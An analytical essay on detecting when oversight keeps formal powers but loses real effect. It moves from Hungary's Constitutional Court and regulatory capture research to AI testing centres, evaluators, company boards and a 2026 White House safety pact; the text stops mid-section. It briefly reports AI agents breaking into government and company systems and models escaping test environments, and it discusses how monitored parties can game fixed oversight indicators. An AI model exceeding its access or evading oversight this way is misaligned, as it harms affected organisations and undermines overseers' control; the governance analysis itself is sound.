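# Measuring when formal oversight of AI becomes hollow while looking intact

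## What does it mean for oversight to become hollow?

Oversight becomes hollow when it keeps its legal powers but loses its effect. The overseers still meet and issue decisions, but the party they are supposed to check does what it would have done anyway. Political scientists have studied this in elected governments that weakened courts, regulators and election commissions without closing them. It can also happen to the bodies that check the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI), whether they are public authorities, outside organisations that test a company's models, or boards inside the companies. Nobody can observe an overseer's real power directly, so anyone who wants to know whether it has shrunk must rely on indicators, which are quantities and events that serve as evidence of it.

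### Hungary after 2010

In 2010 the party Fidesz, led by Viktor Orbán, won 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament, enough to amend the constitution in a single vote (Scheppele, 2018, *Autocratic Legalism*). The new government kept the Constitutional Court but changed how parliament picked its judges. Under the old rule, a committee with one member from each parliamentary group nominated candidates, so government and opposition had to agree on a name. From June 2010, parties sat on the committee in proportion to their seats in parliament, and Fidesz could nominate and elect judges alone. Parliament then enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. In April 2013, judges elected by the governing parties under the new rule gained an eight-to-seven majority.

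Three civil-society groups, the Eötvös Károly Institute, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, measured the effect in *Analysis of the Performance of Hungary's "One-Party Elected" Constitutional Court Judges* (2015). They picked 23 important rulings from 2011 to 2014, on matters such as media law, churches, elections and the courts themselves, and coded each by whether it served the government's probable interests. None of the ten rulings before April 2013 did, compared with ten of the 13 later rulings. If the favourable rulings had been spread at random, the chance of all ten coming after the change of majority would have been about 1 in 4,000, so luck is a poor explanation. The coding is more open to challenge, because the groups chose the cases and judged the government's interests themselves, and they began from the premise that the government had "occupied"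 the court. The constitution also changed during the same period, and an impartial judge applying the new text might have upheld laws that the old text forbade. For these reasons, the size of the shift is less certain than its direction, which is hard to doubt.

Up to April 2013, then, a count of rulings would have made the court look very healthy, even though the government had already found a way around it. In November 2012 the court had ruled against punishing rough sleeping, in December against a definition of the family tied to marriage between a man and a woman, and in March 2013 against parliament's control over which religious groups count as churches. The Fourth Amendment to the new constitution restored all three. It also voided the court's decisions from before the new constitution and limited the court's review of constitutional amendments to questions of procedure. In May 2013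 the court declined to review the amendment.

Hungary's media regulator also stayed in place. Klubrádió, a commercial talk station critical of the government, had been on the air since 1999. In 2020 the regulator refused to renew its Budapest licence, citing minor infractions, and the station lost its frequency in 2021, according to Courthouse News' *Top EU court blasts Hungary for unlawfully silencing independent radio station* (2026). The Court of Justice of the EU did not find a breach of EU law until 26 February 2026, according to its summary of the judgment, *Failure of a Member State to fulfil its obligations* (2026). Verfassungsblog's *The Frequencies of Freedom* (2026) explains that the court rejected Hungary's defence that the regulator had complied with the law in form. The regulator still had the power to take a station off the air, and it used that power on a critic of the government.

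### Four concepts from political science

In *Elections Without Democracy*, Levitsky and Way (2002) use the term *competitive authoritarianism* for governments that are not democratic but leave arenas in which the opposition can challenge the incumbents and even oust them. Levitsky and Way (2020) later counted 35 such regimes in 1990–95 and 32 in 2019, leaving out several countries where power had recently changed hands. Elections in these regimes are unfair, but incumbents can lose them, as Orbán did in April 2026 after sixteen years in office. A court or commission in such a country may well sometimes challenge the government, but that alone is little evidence of its independence.

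The other three concepts describe how a government gets there. *How Democracies Die* (Levitsky and Ziblatt, 2018) compares the process to a football match in which would-be authoritarians capture the referees, sideline some of the other side's best players, and rewrite the rules to lock in their advantage. The referees are courts, prosecutors, tax authorities and regulators. A government usually captures them by quietly replacing neutral officials with loyalists, which protects it from investigation and lets it use these institutions against opponents. In 2009, for example, the Turkish government fined the Doğan media group nearly $2.5 billion for tax evasion. The group had to sell two large newspapers and a television station, and businessmen friendly to the government bought them. Hungary's new electoral rules are an example of the third tactic. In 2014, Fidesz's share of the vote fell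 from 53 percent to 44.5 percent, but the party kept its two-thirds majority.

*On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) describes *executive aggrandizement*, in which elected leaders "weaken checks on executive power one by one", more slowly than in a coup and without any change of leader. Its defining feature is that each step is put to some sort of vote or decreed by a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the will of the people. In Turkey, a 2010 referendum gave the president the power to name 14 of the 17 constitutional judges. A 2014 law gave the justice minister control over the board that disciplines judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts.

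Scheppele uses the term *autocratic legalism* for using an electoral mandate, together with constitutional and legal change, to serve an illiberal agenda. She takes the phrase from the political scientist Javier Corrales, who coined it for Hugo Chávez's Venezuela, and puts more emphasis than he did on making new law. Leaders who do this, she writes, "repurpose rather than abolish the institutions they inherited". She uses the enlargement of Hungary's court to show how hard this is to see. Along with the extra seats, the court received jurisdiction over complaints from individuals, which would bring it many more cases, so critics could not easily tell whether the government was packing the court or giving it the judges it needed.

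### A definition and a test

These concepts describe whole governments, so describing a single overseer requires narrower ones. An *oversight body* is any person, office, board or outside evaluator whose job is to check AI development or use. Its *formal power* is what it may do under a law, charter or contract. Its *actual power* is what it can do in practice against the wishes of those it oversees or those who appoint it. Oversight is *hollow* when formal power is unchanged but actual power has fallen to little or nothing.

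The last words of that definition matter because a gap at a single moment may only mean that the founders promised more than they delivered. Oversight that was weak from the start had no actual power to lose. To show that oversight has *become* hollow, one needs a baseline, either an earlier level of power or a comparable body elsewhere. For the Hungarian court, the baseline is the ten rulings before April 2013.

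Actual power is also always power over somebody. The Hungarian media regulator had plenty of it over Klubrádió. A *captured overseer*, one that serves the party it should check or a political patron, may be formidable towards everyone except that party or patron. A body can equally be hollow without being captured. Its members may object often and sincerely while nobody acts on what they decide, and the Hungarian court was close to that condition in early 2013. (Hungary fits the definition imperfectly, since the Fourth Amendment cut the court's formal power too. Mixed cases are probably the usual ones. A formal cut at least appears in a published text.)

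The definition translates into a counterfactual test with two parts. Oversight has actual power only if the body would in some circumstances decide against the party it oversees, and if that decision would have consequences. Judicial oversight in Venezuela failed the second part in 1999, when a constituent assembly gave itself the power to dissolve other state institutions in violation of an earlier supreme court ruling, and the ruling had no effect. It failed the first part after 2004, when the Chávez government enlarged the successor court from 20 seats to 32 and filled the new posts with loyalists. Levitsky and Ziblatt report that the court did not rule against the government once in the next nine years.

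"Ever" and "anything" both need a strict reading. Hungary's court still ruled against the government in three of the 13 later cases, so it would pass a test that required only one adverse ruling. Scheppele observes that the new autocrats leave "just enough dissent in play" to look tolerant. The decision must therefore concern something that the overseen party would mind losing. The consequence must be a lasting change in that party's conduct, and it must come in time to matter, so a judgment issued five years after a station lost its frequency counts for little.

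### Four hard cases

A body that reviews a well-run organisation may never object, and its record will look the same as that of a body whose members would never dare to. Silence is informative only if the reviewers met cases that called for an objection. Suppose an impartial reviewer would object in 5 percent of cases, and that the cases are independent of one another. Ten reviews in a row would then pass without an objection 60 percent of the time, and a hundred would do so less than 1 percent of the time. But somebody has to estimate the 5 percent, and people will disagree about it. The Eötvös Károly Institute and its partners, for example, found that the Hungarian court had ruled against the government in 57 percent of all the cases they studied, but they did not consider this rate high at all, given the laws concerned. Better evidence comes from cases known to contain a fault, either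 because it came to light later or because an outsider planted it to see whether the reviewers would catch it.

**The threat alone deters.** An overseer may also have an empty record because the other side expects a refusal and never asks. The clearest examples in the political literature involve coercion, but the mechanism is the same. Levitsky and Ziblatt recount that in July 2000 Vladimir Putin told 21 of Russia's wealthiest businessmen that they could go on making money if they stayed out of politics. Most complied, and after the arrest of the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky in 2003 nearly all did. Someone counting arrests would have underestimated the government's power over them. An overseer of this kind passes the test, since it would act and its action would hurt. An observer can tell it from a hollow one by checking whether the party it oversees withdraws drafts, changes plans after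 an informal conversation, or spends money on compliance before any order arrives. Deterrence also wears off, and an overseer that has not acted for years and has lost its experienced staff may be unable to respond when a party defies it.

When a government **openly abolishes** an oversight body, the body's formal and actual power fall to zero together, so no gap remains between them and the public can see the loss. Abolition may do more damage than hollowing, but nobody needs an indicator to detect it. The two can also follow one another. In 1999, Venezuela's supreme court accepted the constituent assembly's claim out of fear for its own survival. Its president, Cecilia Sosa, resigned, saying the court had "committed suicide to avoid being assassinated". Two months later the government's allies dissolved it anyway and set up the Supreme Tribunal of Justice, which ruled in the government's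 favor for nine years. An observer who starts a new record whenever a body changes its name would miss most of this history, so the fair comparison is between what the successor can do and what its predecessor could do.

**Legitimate reform.** An elected government may change an oversight body for good reasons, yet from outside the change can look exactly like capture. In Hungary, Péter Magyar's party Tisza beat Fidesz on 12 April 2026 with 54 percent of the vote and 70 percent of the seats. Fidesz had won almost the same shares of both in 2022, as Sadurski (2026) notes in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*. He writes that Magyar has chosen to use Fidesz's super-majority powers against it, and he leaves open whether this bodes well. In July Magyar dismissed the country's president, Tamás Sulyok, and the head of the Constitutional Court, Péter Polt. In *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting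 Down the Roots*, Jaraczewski (2026) judged the step perilous but necessary. Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, is broadly favourable about the rebuilding, despite "occasional stumbles". Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, considers undoing the damage harder than defeating Orbán was. An observer might have cited a two-thirds majority, a dismissed court president and a new appointee in his place as evidence of capture under Fidesz too.

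Institutional form alone doesn't show whether oversight is hollow, because sound democracies differ so much in form. Scheppele notes that Britain has traditionally had little separation of powers, while the United States has a great deal. By her standard, elected leaders may loosen constitutional constraints only if supermajorities support the change over a sustained period and respect those who disagree. A supermajority of seats won with 54 percent of the vote in one election is thin support by that standard, for Magyar as it was for Orbán.

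The two-part test shows whether a reformed body can still refuse the reformers. That question is narrower and easier to check than whether the reform is legitimate, which the test does not decide. The answer takes time to become clear. In Turkey, Bermeo reports, even critics saw "a democratizing edge" in Erdoğan's early measures because they cut into military and civilian elites with weak democratic credentials, and the removal of 3,000 judges came later.

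The first evidence from Hungary is now coming in. On 2 November 2026 the Constitutional Court elected Pál Sonnevend president for three years, and restoring trust in constitutional justice is among his main aims (Gábor, *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új elnökét*, 2026). A month later, at President Baka's request, the court struck down a bill on state assets, ruling that it favoured private investors, and the bill now goes back to parliament (Pester Lloyd, *Lex MBH-4iG gescheitert*, 2026). So the court has ruled at least once against a parliament that the government controls. Whether the ruling has any effect depends on the parliamentary majority, which has the votes to write the rejected rule into the constitution. Fidesz responded to the court that way in 2013.

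### Who oversees AI at the end of 2026

Government testing centres examine advanced models for dangerous abilities. The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department formerly called CAISI and, before that, the US AI Safety Institute. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and currently has no permanent head and no new published research. Its work with AI companies began with voluntary commitments under President Biden. The American road-safety regulator, by comparison, crashes cars itself, publishes the results and sets national standards. A testing centre can give a model a bad report, but the company or ministers largely decide what happens next.

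The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much more formal power. It supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, and the Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines. This also means that more of its oversight could become hollow. General regulators, such as the US Federal Trade Commission and Europe's data-protection authorities, apply laws on consumer protection, competition or privacy that cover AI companies along with everyone else. They can compel and punish companies, but AI is one of many subjects they handle.

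Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models under agreements with the companies that build them. These agreements typically determine what the evaluators may see and publish, and a company that dislikes the findings can decline to work with them again.

The remaining overseers are inside the companies. Boards can dismiss executives, and a few companies have added special bodies above or beside the board, such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors. Most leading developers have also published safety frameworks that set out which tests a model must undergo and which results should delay or stop its release. The people who apply these frameworks get their formal power from a document that the company wrote and can revise.

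## Does the comparison with failing democracies hold?

Using Hungary's Constitutional Court as a guide to an AI testing centre or a company's safety board means arguing by analogy. Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. In several elected governments, incumbents took away the actual power of courts and regulators while leaving most of their formal power in place, and this left traces that an observer could record.
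2. AI oversight resembles those bodies where it matters. Somebody has the means to weaken the overseer, gains from doing so, and would pay a price for abolishing it openly.
3. Weakening AI oversight in this way leaves similar traces, and outsiders can see them.
4. So the indicators that political scientists use for courts and regulators will also show when AI oversight becomes hollow.

The historical premise has the best support, but it establishes less than it appears to. In Hungary, Turkey and Venezuela, an observer could have dated the change from public records. But scholars picked these countries because their courts had lost power. The cases therefore show what captured courts have in common, but not how many courts went through the same changes and stayed independent. Anyone who relies on an indicator needs to know both.

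The comparison holds for means and motive. Every AI overseer depends on someone else for its members, its money or its access to models, and whoever provides these can cut any of them without changing the founding document. When six AI companies signed a safety accord at the White House in September 2026, they wrote that its checks would give customers and the public "confidence" in the technology, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). A company that publicly drops its overseer loses that benefit, so it has a reason to keep the overseer in name.

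The premise about traces is the weakest of the three. Hungary's court published its rulings, whereas most of what happens inside an AI company stays there until the company or an outsider reveals it. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, recounts that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, broke into the portal of Australia's public health system. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, discovered that OpenAI's agents had also got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the stock-market regulator, which the company had not noticed. A count of known incidents can therefore fall either because a company has become safer or because it discloses less.

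### Where the two settings differ

Most AI oversight bodies are only a few years old, but even a short baseline can be enough to show decline. Ten rulings were enough for Hungary's court, and the earlier publications of CAISSI, the American testing centre, can serve as its baseline. According to ABC News, Congress began asking in August 2026 why the centre no longer released its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

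Conclusions about young oversight bodies are less certain. Suppose an evaluator objected to the first three models it reviewed and to none of the next three. Randomly shuffling those six results would produce this order one time in 20, so the pattern is far weaker evidence than the Hungarian rulings. A young body may also change for innocent reasons, because its founders are still working out what it should do. The objection still holds for bodies with no record at all, and the useful response is to start keeping one now.

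Another difference is that no single incumbent is eroding oversight. Nobody has the control over AI that Fidesz had over Hungary's institutions. Presidents, legislators, rival companies and investors all have some influence and want different things. CAISI's recent history illustrates these competing pressures. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days, and the successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will politicise the findings, while others expect it to bring the centre prominence and perhaps funding. OpenAI, whose models the centre is meant to test, had asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support.

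Oversight can still erode without a single incumbent if one person or group can change an overseer's members, budget or access, and most overseers have somebody like that above them. A chief executive who picks the company's safety committee can replace it with less effort than Orbán needed in 2010, when he first had to get a new rule through parliament. The objection does change the pattern to expect, because with so many actors there is no reason why AI overseers should weaken together or in a fixed order. An observer therefore has to keep a separate record for each body and for each party it oversees, since an average could hide a collapse in one.

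Companies also don't owe outsiders an election. On the usual account, Orbán's changes were wrong because they shielded him from voters who had a right to remove him. The public has no right to remove a chief executive, and an executive who overrules an internal safety board may just be doing their job. This is a good reason not to apply the same moral verdict to companies. The measurement still applies, because whether an overseer's refusal changes anything is a question of fact in both companies and states. The standard can be the company's own promise instead of an election. If a company has told customers that somebody checks its models, they have good reason to ask whether that is true.

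The lack of elections matters more for repairing hollow oversight. Hungarian voters eventually removed the government that had captured the institutions meant to check it. A company with a hollow safety board may instead face lawsuits, regulators, unhappy staff or wary customers, but none of these comes at regular intervals as elections do. After OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open AI models, in July 2026, a legal advocacy group and a law firm brought a class action against the company, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Such a lawsuit requires a visible injury, and oversight can be hollow for a long time before anyone suffers one.

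Much AI oversight is also voluntary. Companies seldom abandon their commitments, although being able to do so gives them less need to hollow them out. Seven companies made commitments to President Biden in July 2023, which were to last until regulation covered much the same ground (Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023). The commitments remained after President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. A company that publicly abandons a commitment attracts attention, which it can avoid by quietly doing less. The comparison with failing democracies is weaker for pledges that have not become part of a law, charter or contract, because they give nobody formal power that could be hollowed out.

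The comparison therefore holds for overseers that once had some power over a particular party and that depend on someone who wants them to have less power. Plenty of AI oversight that looks empty doesn't fit that description.

### Decoupling and drift

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that many organisations have offices and procedures that hardly affect their work because looking proper to the people around them brings money, staff and protection. Taking these structures seriously would often interfere with the work, so managers keep the two separate, a practice called *decoupling*. Managers also avoid close inspection and count whatever is easy to defend. For example, a hospital reports how many patients it treated, not how many it cured. An AI ethics committee with no veto over releases would fit the theory well.

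If decoupling explains a committee's weakness, the committee was powerless from its first meeting. It appeared soon after some outside demand, it resembles the committees of rival companies even when their risks differ, and its members keep their seats because they threaten nothing. If erosion is the explanation, the committee once made an objection that hurt the company, and its members, budget or jurisdiction then changed. An observer who finds a weak committee should therefore look for a time when it won a dispute, and should count a purge of its members as evidence that it once had power.

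*Policy drift* happens when a rule loses force because the world around it changes while its wording stays the same. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, used the idea to explain how Americans lost social protection even though the main programmes survived attempts to cut them. The federal minimum wage is a simple example. It reached $7.25 an hour in 2009, and Congress left it there for more than fifteen years while prices rose by nearly half. Mahoney and Thelen (2010), in *Explaining Institutional Change*, separate drift, which can happen without anyone acting, from *conversion*, in which people redirect an existing rule to new ends. Conversion is close to what Scheppele describes in Hungary.

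Drift should weaken an overseer's power over all parties at once, at the same pace as the outside change, with no dispute, dismissal or budget cut beforehand. Similar bodies in other countries should weaken at about the same time. Updating the rule should also restore the lost power, whereas a new rule would do little to fix a court full of loyalists.

How much this matters depends on how fast conditions change between revisions. If the quantity behind a rule doubles every *d* months and lawmakers revise the rule every *T* months, then just before each revision the rule is off by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*). Prices that rise by 2.5 percent a year take about 28 years to double, so a wage floor that Congress revised every two years would never fall more than about 5 percent behind. Suppose instead that a rule covers AI models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, and that the computation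 needed for the same abilities halves every eight months. After two years, a model with the abilities that worried the lawmakers needs only one-eighth of the computation, so the rule no longer covers it. The EU's AI Act has a threshold of this kind, although the Commission can adjust it and also designate models below it.

The danger can also move to a place the rule doesn't cover. The 2023 commitments included testing models before release. By 2026, some serious incidents were happening during the tests. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company could test every model before release, as it had promised, and still leave this danger unchecked.

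Hacker stressed that people who gain from an outdated rule can cause drift on purpose by blocking every revision. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September 2026 that new technology and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of the House's own AI task force. The task force had published them less than two years earlier. Outside observers can't easily tell whether a legislature is unable to agree on an update or its leaders don't want one, but they can record who proposed a revision and who stopped it.

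### The White House pact

Some overseers are weak because the people who created them gave them little power. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Each company promised four layers of checks on its most advanced models. It will run internal controls on the models' capabilities and behavior during training and deployment. An internal team will verify that the controls work, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess them separately. An independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

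Each company engages its own auditor, who reports to the company's directors. Görgen points out that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, report that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other", while Johnson described it as "a statement of principles". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people and promised to name someone to oversee the agreement. By 8 November his administration had still not explained how it would monitor the companies.

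The six companies received their first deadlines on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Each company must set up its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December, but there is no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

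An auditor under this arrangement could well find against the company. The directors would then decide how to respond, and they have broad powers, including dismissing executives. If they do nothing, the accord doesn't require anyone to tell the public.

When a body is weak by design rather than through erosion, anyone can read its limits in the founding text on the day it is signed. Such a body is not hollow in the strict sense and need not decline. It may even grow stronger, and the December deadlines are a modest step in that direction. An indicator of decline would show nothing unusual about the pact for years, and it would be a serious mistake to take this as a sign of health.

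Opinions of the pact differ mainly over what should come next. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can decide how far their oversight reaches. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the pact needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, finds it "in many ways a positive step" but sees open questions. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it "a start", and the signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. This also leaves room for decoupling, because a company could give an existing team a new title and change nothing else.

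The pact may hide one decline in oversight. Under Biden, leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the government's testing centre. Under the pact, the reports go to the companies' own directors. The new arrangement adds outside auditors and does not cancel the old one, but if it replaces the old one in practice, a public body will have lost information, and the text of the pact won't show that loss. The contracts that the companies sign with their auditors this month will matter more than that text, because they will give the auditors their first formal power. The contracts' terms on access, publication and dismissal can serve as a baseline for judging later changes.

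### Can more regulation mean less control?

*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) goes further than any of these explanations. It holds that growing regulation can make an organisation look better governed while reducing its control over the AI it uses, whereas under decoupling the new structures have little effect on the work. A bank that approves loans with AI can illustrate its four mechanisms. New rules bring in the compliance, legal, data and technology departments, until no one person has clear authority over the system. The bank sets up an ethics committee without a veto. It relies on outside vendors for models and compliance tools, and no longer understands how these work. When something goes wrong, staff who fear liability or are unsure of their authority wait for someone else to act.

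So far, there is no direct evidence for the hypothesis. The paper is conceptual and presents its six propositions as exploratory and in need of systematic testing. For empirical support, it relies on Frimpong and Botchey (2026), which it cites as finding that AI governance roles in many organisations are advisory and short of resources. Decoupling or weak design would explain that finding equally well, and the finding doesn't show that anyone had more control before the rules were introduced. Even a correlation between heavy regulation and weak control would be little evidence for the hypothesis, because regulators pay most attention to organisations such as banks and hospitals, which often run complex systems from outside suppliers and would struggle to control them under any rules.

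The proposition that organisations which add governance without concentrating authority are more likely to suffer inversion is close to true by definition. The claim that extra layers slow intervention is easier to test. If it is right, the time between the first alarm and the shutdown of a faulty system should grow after a new rule takes effect, and grow more in firms under the rule than in similar firms outside it.

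The hypothesis also fits organisations that buy AI better than those that build it, since OpenAI and Google do not depend on a vendor for their main models. The White House pact could still divide responsibility inside such companies, because both the internal team and the board committee must make sure problems get fixed. But all the reports go to one committee, which concentrates authority if its members choose to use it.

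*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) reaches a related result with a formal model of governments that use AI in their own administration. In the model, some official actions are clearly lawful, some clearly unlawful and some open to dispute. To make AI decisions defensible, agencies build a review procedure that passes or flags each action by stable criteria. A later government inherits the procedure and may be autocratic. An autocratic government can study which disputed actions pass and limit itself to those. Better records and more uniform criteria help at first because they deter open violations. Once open violations are rare, further improvements can increase the danger by making it easier to learn which actions will pass.

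Peterson's model builds on the accounts of Bermeo and Scheppele, adding that a government could escape a check without replacing any officials. This is an argument about what could happen, and there is no data yet on how often it does. The same logic applies to any fixed set of indicators, because an executive who knows which ones outsiders watch can keep them steady while the overseer loses its power.

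## How can one tell whether a public overseer is still independent?

A public overseer can lose its independence to the politicians above it or to the companies it checks. Either can lead a testing centre to stop criticising AI models, so its silence alone doesn't show which has happened. A president can dismiss the centre's director, whereas a company has to use lobbying, job offers or its control over information. Protection from one can also make it easier for the other to gain influence. For example, a secure ten-year term leaves a director with little to fear from a president, but it also gives companies ten years to win that director over.

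### Proof of capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people diagnose capture too readily, often because a decision happened to please an industry. They reserve the word for regulation that repeatedly departs from the public interest and serves the regulated industry, because the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. In his chapter on measurement, Carpenter turns the definition into a standard of proof. Anyone alleging capture must:

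- set out a model of what the public interest requires, specific enough for others to refute;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
- show that the industry sought this move and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

Suppose a government centre used to publish the results of its tests of AI models and has stopped. Someone who suspects that AI companies influenced the change might argue that the public interest requires customers to learn about a product's dangerous abilities before they buy it. A critic could reply that detailed reports help attackers, and the accuser would then have to show that the centre also withholds harmless results. The accuser would still need evidence of the companies' part in the change, such as a request for secrecy that the centre granted. Without it, the secrecy may just as well come from cautious security officials.

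Many accusations fail at this last step. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 people, many commentators called the federal offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service, a captive of the oil companies. In a chapter of the same book, Christopher Carrigan argues that much of the agency's conduct had a political explanation. Congress and successive presidents wanted more offshore oil and the revenue from it, and the agency gave them both. Stricter rules on gifts from oil companies would not have changed that.

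Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. Closing a weakly captured testing centre would therefore be a mistake unless something better replaced it.

The same standard can be applied when the influence comes from politicians rather than the industry, but it is harder to meet because elected leaders are entitled to direct most agencies. It is capture if a minister rewrites a testing centre's unfavourable result, but a minister who tells the centre to examine Chinese models before American ones may simply be setting priorities.

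### Staff who change sides

The most popular sign of capture by industry is the "revolving door", the movement of staff between a regulator and the companies it regulates, but the best evidence on its effects is mixed.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied examiners at the US patent office. Examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and they were also lenient towards other likely employers. Later work cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests they were of lower quality. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, studied 336 lawyers at the US stock-market regulator in 284 civil cases. On average, the prospect of a private job seemed to make these lawyers pursue cases harder, presumably because a tough record shows employers their skill. Part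 of the sample did show some signs of leniency.

The patent study could tell these two situations apart because it matched each decision with the examiner's later employer. A count of job moves alone would not have been enough. An observer of AI oversight would need a similar record of which official worked on which company's models and where that official went next. The observer could then compare the official's findings on the future employer with colleagues' findings on the same company.

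AI testing would produce many such moves even if everyone behaved well. Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of them learned at the companies that build those models. A centre that refused to hire them might be more independent but less able to find problems in the models.

### Counting departures

Economists have long tried to measure independence from politicians, mainly at central banks, because governments are tempted to demand cheap money before an election. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, compared two approaches. Their legal index, which covers 72 countries, scores what the law says about the governor's appointment and dismissal, control over policy, the bank's objectives and its lending to the government. The other measure ignores the law and counts how often governors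 leave:

turnover rate = departures ÷ years observed

A rate of 0.25 means one departure every four years on average. Between 1950 and 1989, rates ranged from 0.03 in Iceland to 0.93 in Argentina, where governors lasted about 13 months. Cukierman and colleagues put the warning threshold between 0.2 and 0.25. Governments commonly serve for four or five years, so governors with shorter terms will probably depend on the government of the day.

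Stronger legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing countries, where the turnover rate was the better guide. A plausible explanation is that the law describes practice only where governments usually obey it.

Turnover can mislead in both directions, however. Cukierman and colleagues noted that an obedient governor may stay for a long time. An example outside central banking is Péter Polt, a former parliamentary candidate for Fidesz who was Hungary's chief prosecutor from 2010 to 2025. His office had no turnover in those fifteen years, yet critics accused him of sparing the government's allies.

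High turnover can also result from poor performance. In *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?*, Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008) collected data on central bank governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004. Governors were more likely to leave office when inflation was high, around elections, during political instability and towards the end of their terms. High inflation may therefore have caused some of the departures that earlier work had treated as a cause of inflation. Once Dreher and colleagues allowed for this, turnover no longer helped explain differences in inflation between countries, and they concluded that turnover was a poor indicator of independence.

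The International Monetary Fund's 2026 study of 132 changes of governor considers political motive as well as timing. This answers much of the objection, because it distinguishes a governor who retires on schedule from one whom a president dismisses over interest rates. But someone has to judge the motive in each case, and governments seldom announce a political one. An observer who records only departures that everybody agrees were political will miss a governor who resigns under pressure but cites family reasons.

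### Does legal protection work?

Regulators of telecoms, energy or medicines usually have a founding law that researchers can score as they do for central banks. Fabrizio Gilardi adapted the central-bank index for these regulators. His version covers the status of an agency's head and board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and organisation, and its regulatory powers.

In *Shall the Law Set Them Free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2013) compared regulators in different countries and concluded that formal independence promotes actual independence. Gilardi and Maggetti (2011), in *The Independence of Regulatory Authorities*, are more doubtful. Maggetti had earlier compared agencies in Western Europe and found formal independence neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. An agency's age, the number of political actors who could veto a change, and its ties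 to similar agencies abroad also mattered.

These findings are compatible. Legal protection could make an agency more likely to be independent without being necessary or sufficient, just as smoking greatly raises the risk of lung cancer without being either. Hanretty and Koop's result is a reason to write protections into law, and Maggetti's is a reason to keep checking afterwards. However, governments that already respect their regulators may be the ones that pass strong laws, in which case the laws explain less of the agencies' independence.

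Strong protection may also change how politicians seek control. In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, Ennser-Jedenastik (2016) examined more than 700 top appointments in 16 Western European countries. People with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the job when the agency had greater formal independence. This makes sense, since a government that can't easily give orders to an agency or dismiss its head has more reason to appoint an ally at the start. Appointments therefore deserve the closest attention at a well-protected body. Where protection is weak, political control is more likely to take the form of dismissals, direct instructions and new reporting lines.

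### The American testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has weak legal protection. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025. A body that a secretary can remake in this way would score low on any legal index of independence.

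Its formal powers are modest too. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for national security risks, and assesses both American and foreign systems. None of these functions lets it stop a release or compel a company to hand over a model. Its power over companies comes mainly from finding things out and telling others, so its publications are unusually important.

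**The directors.** The centre has had at least three directors since its founding, as well as an acting head.

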